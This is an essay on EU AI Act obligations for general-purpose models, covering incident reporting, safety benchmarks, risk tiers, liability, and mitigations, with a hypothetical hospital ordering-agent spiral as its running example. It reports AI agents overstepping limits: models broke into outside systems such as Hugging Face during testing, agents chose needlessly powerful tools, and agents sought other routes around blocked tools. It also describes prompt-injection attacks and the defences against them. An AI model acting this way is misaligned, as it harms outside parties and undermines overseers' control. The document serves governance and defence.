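Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. This access helps outsiders test the model, but it doesn't include the usage data they would need to study social effects.

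A provider may have to revise its assessment because of what it learns from monitoring. Under Measure 7.6, it has to update its report to the AI Office if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because customers are integrating the model in materially different ways. A provider that had assumed staff approve every purchase would probably have to update its report if it learned that most hospitals had switched approval off. Providers also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

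Serious incidents have fixed reporting deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadlines apply even if that involvement was indirect or the provider only has reasonable grounds to suspect it.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
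| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response, as far as the provider knows them. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

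Suppose a patient dies on 1 March because a ward has run out of medicine. Three weeks later, the hospital traces the shortage to its ordering agent and tells the software company, which informs the model's developer on 2 April. The developer's first report is due on 12 April, six weeks after the death. If the hospital records only a supply problem, the developer may never learn of its model's part in the death, and no reporting deadline applies. To reduce this risk, the Code has providers tell customers and users how to report incidents, and has them search media reports, social media and incident databases.

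Incident reports work best for sudden harms with an identifiable victim. Small biases spread over millions of conversations have no start date, and no single case may ever cross the threshold for a serious incident. The same is true of the ordering spiral in its early weeks, when every hospital still gets its 20 units. For harms like these, the Code's broad duty to monitor matters more than its reporting deadlines, but it is also the part that leaves the most to the provider's discretion.

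### The case for safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, so that anyone can compare models. Most benchmarks measure capability, while safety benchmarks measure harmful behaviour, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) recommends using both kinds when deciding which models carry systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Although the Joint Research Centre published the study, it doesn't represent the Commission's position, and it predates the final Code.

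Testing for harmful behaviour directly is better than inferring it from general ability, because a highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and a less capable one may still comply with a request to help with a cyberattack. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat and can already reveal problems. In AI Luminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models failed more than 10% of the time.

To limit costs, Vanschoren proposes two tiers. All models would take cheap capability tests, along with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only those above a capability threshold, or intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would take the full safety tests. This partly undermines the argument for safety benchmarks, because a weaker model that readily helps with cyberattacks could fall below the threshold, pass the two early checks and never be given the test that would reveal the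 problem. Adding a short cyberattack and weapons test to the first tier would reduce this risk at modest cost.

Some widely used benchmarks also leave out capabilities listed in the Code. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies in that list. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned false answers and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. A provider therefore couldn't rely on these six benchmarks to meet the Code. Other tests may cover these capabilities, since the six were mostly older, general tests and two of them supplied almost 90% of the questions. The paper also cites research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect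 a model's general ability more than any specific safety feature.

Even a complete benchmark would measure mainly the capability layer. Suppose one model fails 10% of the time and receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month, while another fails 1% of the time and receives 10 million. The second has the better score but gives 100,000 harmful answers a month, compared with 1,000 from the first. Vanschoren's study treats reach as a separate criterion partly for this reason. It also acknowledges that fixed tests can miss complex interactions and need support from human testers and monitoring after release.

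A bad score therefore justifies examining a model more closely or delaying its release, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model will be harmless in use. Similarly, a test of coding speed could not have predicted that releases would rise by only 30% or that reviewers would have twice as much to read.

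## Judging acceptable risk and dividing responsibility

A test result can justify releasing a model only after someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code of Practice, the developer makes that decision for its own model. For risks that come from the model's connections to other systems, the developer often has to decide with little knowledge of how customers use the model.

### From evidence to a release decision

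Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a provider to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, usually as a series of risk tiers. Samwald and colleagues specify that the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, with at least one above the model's current level. The provider also has to leave a safety margin for safeguards that fail, later improvements to the model, and tests that underestimate it. If its limit is a 1 in 500 chance each year that a medicine shortage causes a death, and its past estimates have been up to three times too low, it would need an estimate below 1 in 1,500.

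If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. If the provider goes ahead, it must explain in its report to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning.

Older industries set limits on harm itself. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which treat the model's abilities as a proxy for risk.

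This works fairly well for weapons, because a model that can't help anyone build one can't cause that harm. It works badly for the fifty hospitals, because the same model can lead to different outcomes. Their orders eventually settle if 39 of them use the ordering rule that causes the spiral, but grow without limit if 40 do. A more capable model might be safer because it misreads fewer notices, or more dangerous because hospitals let it place larger orders.

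Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society that looked for something better. They note that capability tests show only the least a model can do, and can miss dangers in a model that is strong at some tasks and weak at others. They recommend tiers based on the probability and severity of harm where developers can estimate both, and tiers based on scenarios where the estimates would be too uncertain. Capability tiers would be the last resort. In a scenario-based scheme, the complete scenario is the highest tier and its early signs are the lower ones. For the hospitals, the tiers might be:

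| Tier | What happens | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders stay close to what patients use | Routine monitoring |
| 2 | Orders grow but deliveries don't | Limit the size of orders |
| 3 | One ward has no medicine for more than a day | Require staff to approve every order |
| 4 | Several hospitals run out in the same week | Stop the agents from ordering |

The Code lets a provider use criteria other than capability tiers where those tiers don't suit a risk, which would cover shortages. For the four mandatory risks, the provider must use capability tiers, although it may add other measures to them.

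Fundamental rights are harder to fit into any such scheme. A bank, for example, could hardly announce that one discriminatory rejection in 1,000 is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to let the public help set such limits, for instance through panels, but they also cite a warning that these harms are difficult to express in risk management terms.

### How small increases add up

Many developers judge only marginal risk, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the developers' baselines vary widely. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

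A baseline that moves with every release lets risk accumulate. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first:

1.1^10 ≈ 2.59

None of the ten comparisons shows an increase of more than 10%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Two rival companies could produce the same cumulative increase by taking turns releasing models, each comparing its new model with the other's latest.

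Marginal comparisons can also miss a sudden change. When a second hospital adopts the ordering rule, the weekly order the agents settle on rises by about 0.5%. The 39th hospital raises it by 83%, from 120 units to 220, and the 40th removes the limit. An assessor who measured the effect of adding one hospital early on would have no reason to expect this.

Marginal risk measures what a release decision would change. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model or a search engine, withholding another model protects few people and deprives honest users of it. A comparison of two models also stays correct when a test underestimates both models' risks by the same factor.

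Ziosi and colleagues point to a similar rule in European transport, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ten new trains in a row under GAMAB would leave the risk per journey no higher than before, whereas a rule that allows a 10% increase each time would let the risk keep rising.

The defence is also weaker when many companies rely on it. If ten developers each count the other nine models as part of the baseline, all ten can report a marginal risk close to zero, however dangerous the models are together.

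### Absolute limits, fixed baselines and totals

The alternatives would treat the ten releases differently. In this table, the risk of a serious accident starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and rises by 10% with each release.

| Rule | First release it would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the previous release | None | Increases accumulate |
| At most 50% above a fixed baseline | Fifth | The baseline may itself be too risky |
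| At most 1 in 500 a year | Eighth | It needs a trustworthy estimate of absolute risk |
| At most 1 in 100 a year for all developers together | Depends on the other developers | Someone has to add up the risks and share out the total |

An absolute risk limit for each model doesn't limit the total risk from all models. If six developers each release a model with a 1 in 500 chance of causing an accident each year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 1.2% a year. Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts risk from all companies collectively, while debate tends to focus on the procedures of individual companies. They want developers to use more standardised methods so that governments can calculate the overall risk. They also call the choice of limits an important political question that, without regulation, is left to the companies.

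The total is the right measure of systemic impact, but nobody can calculate it yet. A fixed baseline is a more practical start, because a developer only needs to keep an old model or its test results and compare every later release with them. Marginal comparisons would still be useful for choosing between two versions of a model or two safeguards.

A developer may also want to weigh the benefits against the risks. Caputo and colleagues accept that benefits could justify some extra risk, but consider them currently too hard to measure for a good comparison. Ziosi and colleagues find cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions.

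Robust decision making, a technique planners use for climate and disaster risks, tests each option against many possible futures. A developer might consider futures in which 15, 30 or 45 hospitals use the ordering rule. Without a cap, orders would settle with 15 or 30 hospitals but escalate with 45. With a cap of 20 units a week, they would remain stable in all three cases, so the developer could choose the cap without predicting how many hospitals will sign up. The technique is largely untested for frontier AI.

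### What each party has to document

All these decisions depend on information that is split between developers and downstream providers. EU law tries to bring it together mainly through documents.

| Who provides it | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | The model's capabilities and limits | Downstream providers |
| Developer that follows the Code's safety chapter | Its risk assessment, including assumptions about integration | AI Office |
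| The same developer | How the model is integrated into AI systems, as far as it knows | AI Office, on request |
| Some deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Effects on fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority |

The third row comes from Measure 10.1 of the Code. The description must be detailed and explain how the software components feed into one another, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of this. The condition is reasonable because developers can't document connections they don't know about, but it also gives them a reason not to ask. A developer that surveys its customers has more to record than a competitor that doesn't, and may have to revise its risk assessment.

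Other parts of the Code encourage providers to learn how their models are used. Samwald and colleagues stress cooperation with downstream providers, possibly through information-sharing agreements. A provider must also review its safety framework at least once a year and consider how it expects people to use its models over the next twelve months. But a general forecast of the healthcare market that omits the wholesaler could meet that requirement.

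A downstream provider has no general duty to tell the model's developer what it has built. The rights assessments in the last row go to an authority instead, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is still consulting on a template for them. They also cover only certain high-risk uses, and software that buys medicine isn't clearly one of them. The hospitals' agents could therefore operate without anyone having to describe the whole arrangement.

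The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* also focuses on passing warnings down the chain. If developers can't resolve a security threat, they must tell the organisations that operate the system, which must tell end users. The warning should include possible effects and recommended actions. This would help a hospital protect its own agent, but the developer wouldn't learn from it that 49 other hospitals had the same arrangement.

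Part of the problem is deciding where one system ends and another begins. Ziosi and colleagues note that standards call for each organisation to identify its role, such as developer or customer, but one company can have several roles, and a customer that retrains a model becomes partly its developer. They mention proposals for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a system. A hospital's list might name the model and its version, the program that connects it to the wholesaler, and the data centre where it runs. This would help the hospital plan for an outage. Comparing all fifty lists would also reveal the shared model, but an organisation would need the right to collect them.

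The EU's approach to agents is also unsettled. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission published an answer that described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

### Responsibility inside the developer

Even when a developer has the right information, it may not reach anyone with the authority to delay a release. Commitment 8 of the Code deals with this by dividing the work among four roles. The recommended arrangement is:

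| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | A different executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The executive who monitors risk must not also run the business that creates it. Otherwise, the person with a launch date to meet could decide how seriously to take a warning. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

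The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on the four roles because they most need clarification, and offers a detailed checklist for them. It also compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and sets priorities for the resources and culture the roles need. Companies must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

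Clear roles should make it harder for a known problem to go unaddressed. They help less with integration risks, because all four roles are inside one company. A chief risk officer can demand data from the research team but has no authority over a hospital or a wholesaler unless the company's contracts provide it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, governs evaluations and fining procedures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission demands access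 to a model, it can set a deadline and specify how fast the model must respond, so a provider can't frustrate an evaluation with a slow connection.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about:

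- protection against theft of a model by people or by AI
- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what companies do with outside safety recommendations
- how companies monitor the use of a model after release
- compliance with copyright rules, a question that went to more than 30 companies

Monitoring is the subject closest to interoperability risk, but the reported questions don't mention how customers connect a model to other software. Mätzler does note that the AI Office has opened a channel for downstream providers to report problems. A hospital software company could use it to warn the regulator directly.

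The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests were only a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission then focused on the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

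By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its reach. Stanciuc explains that the Act exempts research and that both incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports a broad view because its signatories, including both companies, accept that they should assess risk during development as well as after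 release. However, the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the exemption applies, a developer could connect a test to the internet and harm an outside company without breaching the Act's rules for models.

Staffing limits how much the AI Office can check. Before the powers took effect, it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models slightly lower, at 36. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers object that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including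 test results.

### Liability and the American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law. The main federal guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations using it should describe a system's purpose and setting and consider its effects on individuals, communities and society, which is broader than applying a capability threshold.

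*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

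Liability could influence developers even where no regulator is monitoring them. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage to outsiders, and repairing it costs $1 million. A developer liable for the damage can avoid an expected loss of $5 million a year by making the repair, whereas one that is not liable saves $1 million by leaving the fault unrepaired.

The intrusion into Hugging Face seems to be the kind of case the draft is meant for, because nobody had told the models to attack that company. The ordering spiral is a much harder case. Each agent does what its hospital told it to do, so a court might not regard the orders it places as unintended actions.

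A court might also be unable to blame any one developer. Suppose seven developers each supply agents to seven hospitals, and the fiftieth hospital keeps ordering 20 units and runs short. If any one developer had stayed out of the market and its hospitals had ordered normally, the other 42 would still have sustained the spiral. A court that asked whether the shortage would have happened without a particular developer's model would have to answer yes for each of the seven. The fiftieth hospital might then recover nothing, unless the law let the court divide the loss among the developers.

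### Should developers or deployers carry the main duty?

There are good practical reasons to put most of the duty on developers. Developers are few, they have money and technical staff, and one correction to a model can protect every customer. A small hospital can't examine a frontier model, and its supplier may not be able to either. Developers may also be the only private companies that can detect the same pattern of requests across many customers.

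Critics of this approach argue that harm depends on the setting as much as on the model. A developer can't predict every use, and restricting the model to prevent a rare harm may also block many useful applications. The hospital decides what the agent may buy and whether a pharmacist approves the order. It can also set a cap more cheaply than anyone else. If a cap costs each hospital $1,000, all fifty could have one for $50,000, but they have less reason to pay if the developer will cover any damage.

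Neither argument justifies giving one side all the duties. Developers should answer for faults that customers share, such as when the model misreads a certain notice wherever it appears. Deployers should answer for the permissions they grant, provided the developer has told them about the model's known weaknesses. Where a contract lets the developer change the model without notice, more responsibility should move back to the developer, because the hospital can no longer rely on its own tests.

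This division would work better if Measure 10.1 required developers to ask large business customers what actions their integrations let the model take, which outside systems it can reach and whether a person approves its decisions. Customers might object to revealing trade secrets, and the answers would soon go out of date. Limiting the questions to uses that can spend money or affect essential services would reduce both problems.

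A developer that asked its customers would still learn only about those customers. If seven developers each supplied seven hospitals, none of them would find the 40 hospitals needed for a spiral. Only an authority that received all seven sets of answers could find them. The AI Office has about 40 safety staff, so it could probably make such comparisons in only a few sectors.

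## Measures that reduce the risks, and the evidence for them

Safety engineers prefer measures that don't depend on anyone behaving correctly. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual ranking, which puts designs that remove the danger first, guards that contain it second, and instructions and warnings last. For the hospitals, an agent without permission to change suppliers is a safe design, a limit on order size is a guard, and a manual that tells staff to check large orders is a warning. Several experiments from 2026 support this ranking for AI agents, although most were simulations.

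| Measure | Who has to act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Hospital and its software supplier | Setting up each new tool |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Hospital | Staff time and attention |
| Separating data from instructions | Software supplier | A less flexible agent |
| Version pinning and rollback | Software supplier and model developer | Testing every update; later repairs |
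| Order limits | Wholesaler | Some real needs go unmet |
| Circuit breakers | Wholesaler or another shared service | Good orders stop along with bad ones |
| Agent identification and records | Everyone in the chain | Storage, privacy and trade secrets |
| Second model provider | Hospital | A second contract and set of tests |
| Manual fallback and drills | Hospital | Staff time |
| Staged release | Model developer | Later benefits for most users |
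| Incident sharing | Developers, customers and regulators | Paperwork and embarrassment |
| Public reserves | Government | Stock that may expire unused |

### Safer connections

Giving a hospital's agent only the permissions it needs limits the damage from any mistake, whatever the cause. Relying on the agent to avoid needlessly powerful tools is much less reliable. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could all do the job, three of them needlessly powerful. In more than 30% of tasks, six of the models used a needlessly powerful tool before trying all the safer ones. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 did it 5 times as its first choice, 13 times after trying one safer tool and 35 times after trying two.

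Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably help. A small Qwen model's rate of using needless power rose from 50% to 61% after one form of training to refuse harmful requests. Training aimed at this habit worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%.

Labelling each tool with its level of power takes less work. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and found that labels cut needless use of more powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't have this effect. In the best result, labels combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool raised the share of tasks finished safely from 18.8% to 51.1%. Almost half the tasks were still not finished safely, so the hospital also needs limits that the software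 enforces. These take more upkeep because every new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

#### Asking a person to confirm

Software can also ask a person to confirm any irreversible action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps, about 20 percentage points more than those who set standing rules in advance. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the requests that followed.

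Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a far lower figure. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one routine permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

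The two results probably differ because bad actions were much rarer in Anthropic's test. More than a third of the actions in Yan's test were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw a single bad request among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and an order for 200 units instead of 20 may be harder for a person or an automated check to spot than a dangerous command.

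Constant requests for approval also lead people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the software to approve everything.

Hospitals would do better to have AI agents ask staff for approval less often, and on larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that a request should state whether the action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should get stronger checks. A pharmacist could be asked to approve one weekly order marked "200 units, ten times last week's, no returns" instead of each of the twenty steps needed to place it. If the pharmacist refuses, the system has to block the order itself, because agents often look for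 another route when a tool is blocked.

#### Separating data from instructions

CaMeL, a design explained in *CaMeLoT* (2026), protects against prompt injection by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. That model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns the values the program needs. The software records where each value came from and who may read it, so it can refuse to pass a value to the wrong place.

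With this design, a supplier's notice containing an instruction for purchasing software to double its next order couldn't add a step to the hospital's plan. But a false statement that stock is low could still enter as data and start an ordering spiral. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents but leaves a similar limit in place, because untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the program follows.

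Screening incoming text is easier to add to an existing product. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against three Claude models without Anthropic's automated screening and checks, and none succeeded with them, so most of those models' resistance came from something other than the added checks. OpenAI's automatic review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

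#### Pinning a version

A hospital can also protect itself from unannounced changes to its model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes an alias such as "gpt-4o", which may move to a newer version, from a dated name that always refers to the same version. The hospital's supplier can pin the dated version, test the next one on real stock notices and keep the old one available. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a formal review when an update fails such tests. It cites research showing that an update can improve average performance and still break particular tasks.

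Pinning works only if the developer offers fixed versions. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that when a developer changes a hosted model without notice, the model in use may not be the one in the compliance documents. Pinning also keeps old faults in place until someone approves the fix. Rolling back software can be quick, as in OpenAI's outage of 14 July 2026, but it can't bring back medicine that the wholesaler has already shipped to the wrong hospital.

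### An order cap and its exceptions

Better connections wouldn't stop the ordering spiral, in which fifty agents inflate their orders to make up for short deliveries and so make deliveries shorter. Suppose the wholesaler accepts no more than 22 units a week from each hospital, 10% above normal use. Each agent would try to order 27.5 units, but total orders can't exceed:

50 × 22 = 1,100

The wholesaler fills about 91% of each order, every hospital receives 20 units, and the escalation stops.

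The wholesaler has to enforce the cap on every hospital. If only eleven hospitals adopted it, the other 39 would settle at 242 units a week each. The eleven would then receive about 2 units each, so no hospital has a reason to volunteer.

The cap also blocks a hospital with a real emergency, such as one that needs 40 units after a major accident. Raising the cap for all fifty hospitals would help in a calm week, when the others order 20, but not in a spiral.

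| Cap per hospital | Total orders in a spiral | Emergency hospital receives in a calm week | Emergency hospital receives in a spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 22 | 1,100 | 22 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 29.7 | 20 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 39.2 | 20 |

In a spiral every agent orders up to the cap, so a higher cap increases every order without increasing deliveries. It also leaves a hospital that orders honestly with less. One that orders only the 20 units it needs would receive 18.2 under a cap of 22, but 10.1 under a cap of 40.

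An exception for a single hospital does work. A pharmacist, rather than the agent, would report the ward's stock, the number of patients and the quantity needed. The wholesaler would fill that order first, for one week only. The hospital would get its 40 units, and the other 49 hospitals would share the remaining 960 units, or about 19.6 units each.

The wholesaler should approve the request at once and check it afterwards, because a wrong refusal could lead to a death, while a wrong approval takes less than half a unit from each of the other hospitals. This is reasonable only while exceptions are rare. If ten hospitals claimed 40 units each, the remaining forty would receive only 15 each. After the third request in a week, for example, the decision could pass to a health authority that can compare the hospitals' needs.

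Alternatively, the wholesaler could ration by each hospital's use over the past year instead of by this week's order. The agents might still inflate their orders, but this would no longer take medicine from other hospitals. A hospital whose patient numbers had grown would get only its old share until someone reviewed it.

#### Evidence for limits

The closest experimental evidence comes from Long and colleagues, who limited each agent's budget in the Beer Game, the simulated supply chain of four companies. Total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, they report a saving of 3% in one part of the paper and 22% in another. The variation between identical runs of that model fell from 26% of the average cost to 12%. The limit in the Qwen test was loose, at twice total customer demand. Long and colleagues warn that a very tight limit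 could stop agents from responding to real changes in demand or supply.

Asking the same model up to 100 times and using its most common answer did not make orders steadier. Training one shared model on the experience of all four companies did more, cutting average costs from 1,585 to 952. But training a separate model for each company on its own costs left the group worse off than no training. The same might happen if fifty hospitals each tuned an agent to their own needs.

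### Stopping and tracing agents

A circuit breaker stops activity when something looks wrong. *HiveMind* (2026) describes one that checks the last 20 requests. If more than half have failed, it blocks new requests for ten seconds and then lets one through as a test. This could relieve a wholesaler's stock service that was failing under too many requests. It would not stop the ordering spiral, because every order in the spiral is valid.

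To counter the spiral, the wholesaler would need a breaker that responds to total orders. If it froze automatic orders at the previous week's level whenever the total passed 1,200, it would act in the first week, when orders reach 1,250. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes, but does not test, breakers with several levels, from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* mentions a related idea from a researcher named Dhar, an agent that watches for early signs of disruption. Dhar didn't test this idea either.

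Identifying the model behind each order would make it easier to find the cause. If every order listed the hospital, the model and its version, the wholesaler could see that fifty growing orders came from the same model. Anthropic found its test incidents by searching old activity records, but one had happened months earlier. Records prevent harm only if someone checks them in time and has the authority to stop the agent.

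Checking every message between agents takes a lot of computation. *MAS-Shield* (2025) reduces the work by concentrating on the most critical agents and starting with light checks by small models. In laboratory tests of several kinds of threat, it had a recovery rate of 92.5% with over 70% less checking work than earlier methods. A sophisticated attack could still get past it if all the small models shared the same weakness.

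### Backups that fail differently

A second model provider is useful only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask which data centres each provider uses and test both models on the same confusing stock notices.

Switching providers can itself cause a failure. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes how 100 requests moved at once to a backup provider with a strict limit, such as 15 requests a minute. The backup accepted a few and refused the rest, which all retried together exactly two seconds later. This kept happening, so the backup never recovered. The remedy is to make each request wait longer after every refusal and to add a random delay so that the requests spread out.

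Fifty hospitals with the same backup could cause the same jam. If each hospital's weekly order takes 20 requests, they need 1,000 between them, which would take over an hour at a limit of 15 a minute. Paid services usually allow more, but a hospital should find out what its backup provider can handle when every customer switches on the same day.

Ordering by telephone doesn't depend on any model, but staff have to remember how to do it. As a drill, a hospital could place its order by hand one week in thirteen, or four times a year, which would also show how often its pharmacists disagree with the agent. Some drills should involve all the hospitals at once, because a hospital practising alone wouldn't discover how long the wholesaler takes to handle everyone's calls. If each call takes ten minutes and the wholesaler has one clerk, fifty calls take more than eight hours.

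### Release, reporting and reserves

Anthropic released its automated check in stages. In August 2026 the check became the default for individual and team customers of the coding product, but it stayed optional for large businesses so that their administrators could review it. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the check to most Claude apps. The rollout shows that staged release is commercially practical, but not how much harm it prevents.

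A staged release of the ordering agents would help only if the developer also monitored the hospitals still waiting for them, because those hospitals can lose medicine to hospitals that already have agents. A developer that monitored only its own customers would see no reason to stop the release.

Incident sharing has a mixed record. Ziosi and colleagues cite research finding that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any observable response, and they warn that a growing number of reports could overload regulators. The disclosure of the intrusion into Hugging Face worked better, since it led Anthropic to check its own tests. It was easy to act on because it gave other developers a specific fault to look for, an overlooked route to the internet. The improvements Ziosi and colleagues list include emergency rollback plans and a requirement for reports to include the progress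 of repairs.

Governments can also pay for protection that works whatever the cause of a failure, whether a model, a data centre or a factory. A public reserve of 1,000 units would supply all fifty hospitals for a week. It has to grow slowly, because supply only just meets normal use and sudden stockpiling starts the spiral. If the manufacturer made 20 extra units a week, the reserve would take 50 weeks to fill. The main argument for using public money is that each hospital would have little reason to pay for the reserve alone, since the others would benefit too.

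### What experts expected to work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate 27 measures that model providers could take. They invited 303 people in August 2024 and received 76 complete responses. Three measures stood out when the experts judged each one against four areas of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, biased treatment, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

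| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce risk, across the four areas |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |

These figures show how many experts agreed that a measure would reduce risk, not how much it would reduce it, so a measure with 91% agreement might still have only a small effect. The experts in the survey had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Only 7.9% of them worked in industry, so the results may not reflect practical difficulties. The list of measures left out order caps, backup providers and manual ordering, because these are mainly up to customers and wholesalers.

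The EU has since made two of the three measures mandatory for providers of models with systemic risk, who must assess risks before release and report serious incidents. Mandatory incident reporting remains concentrated in the EU, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

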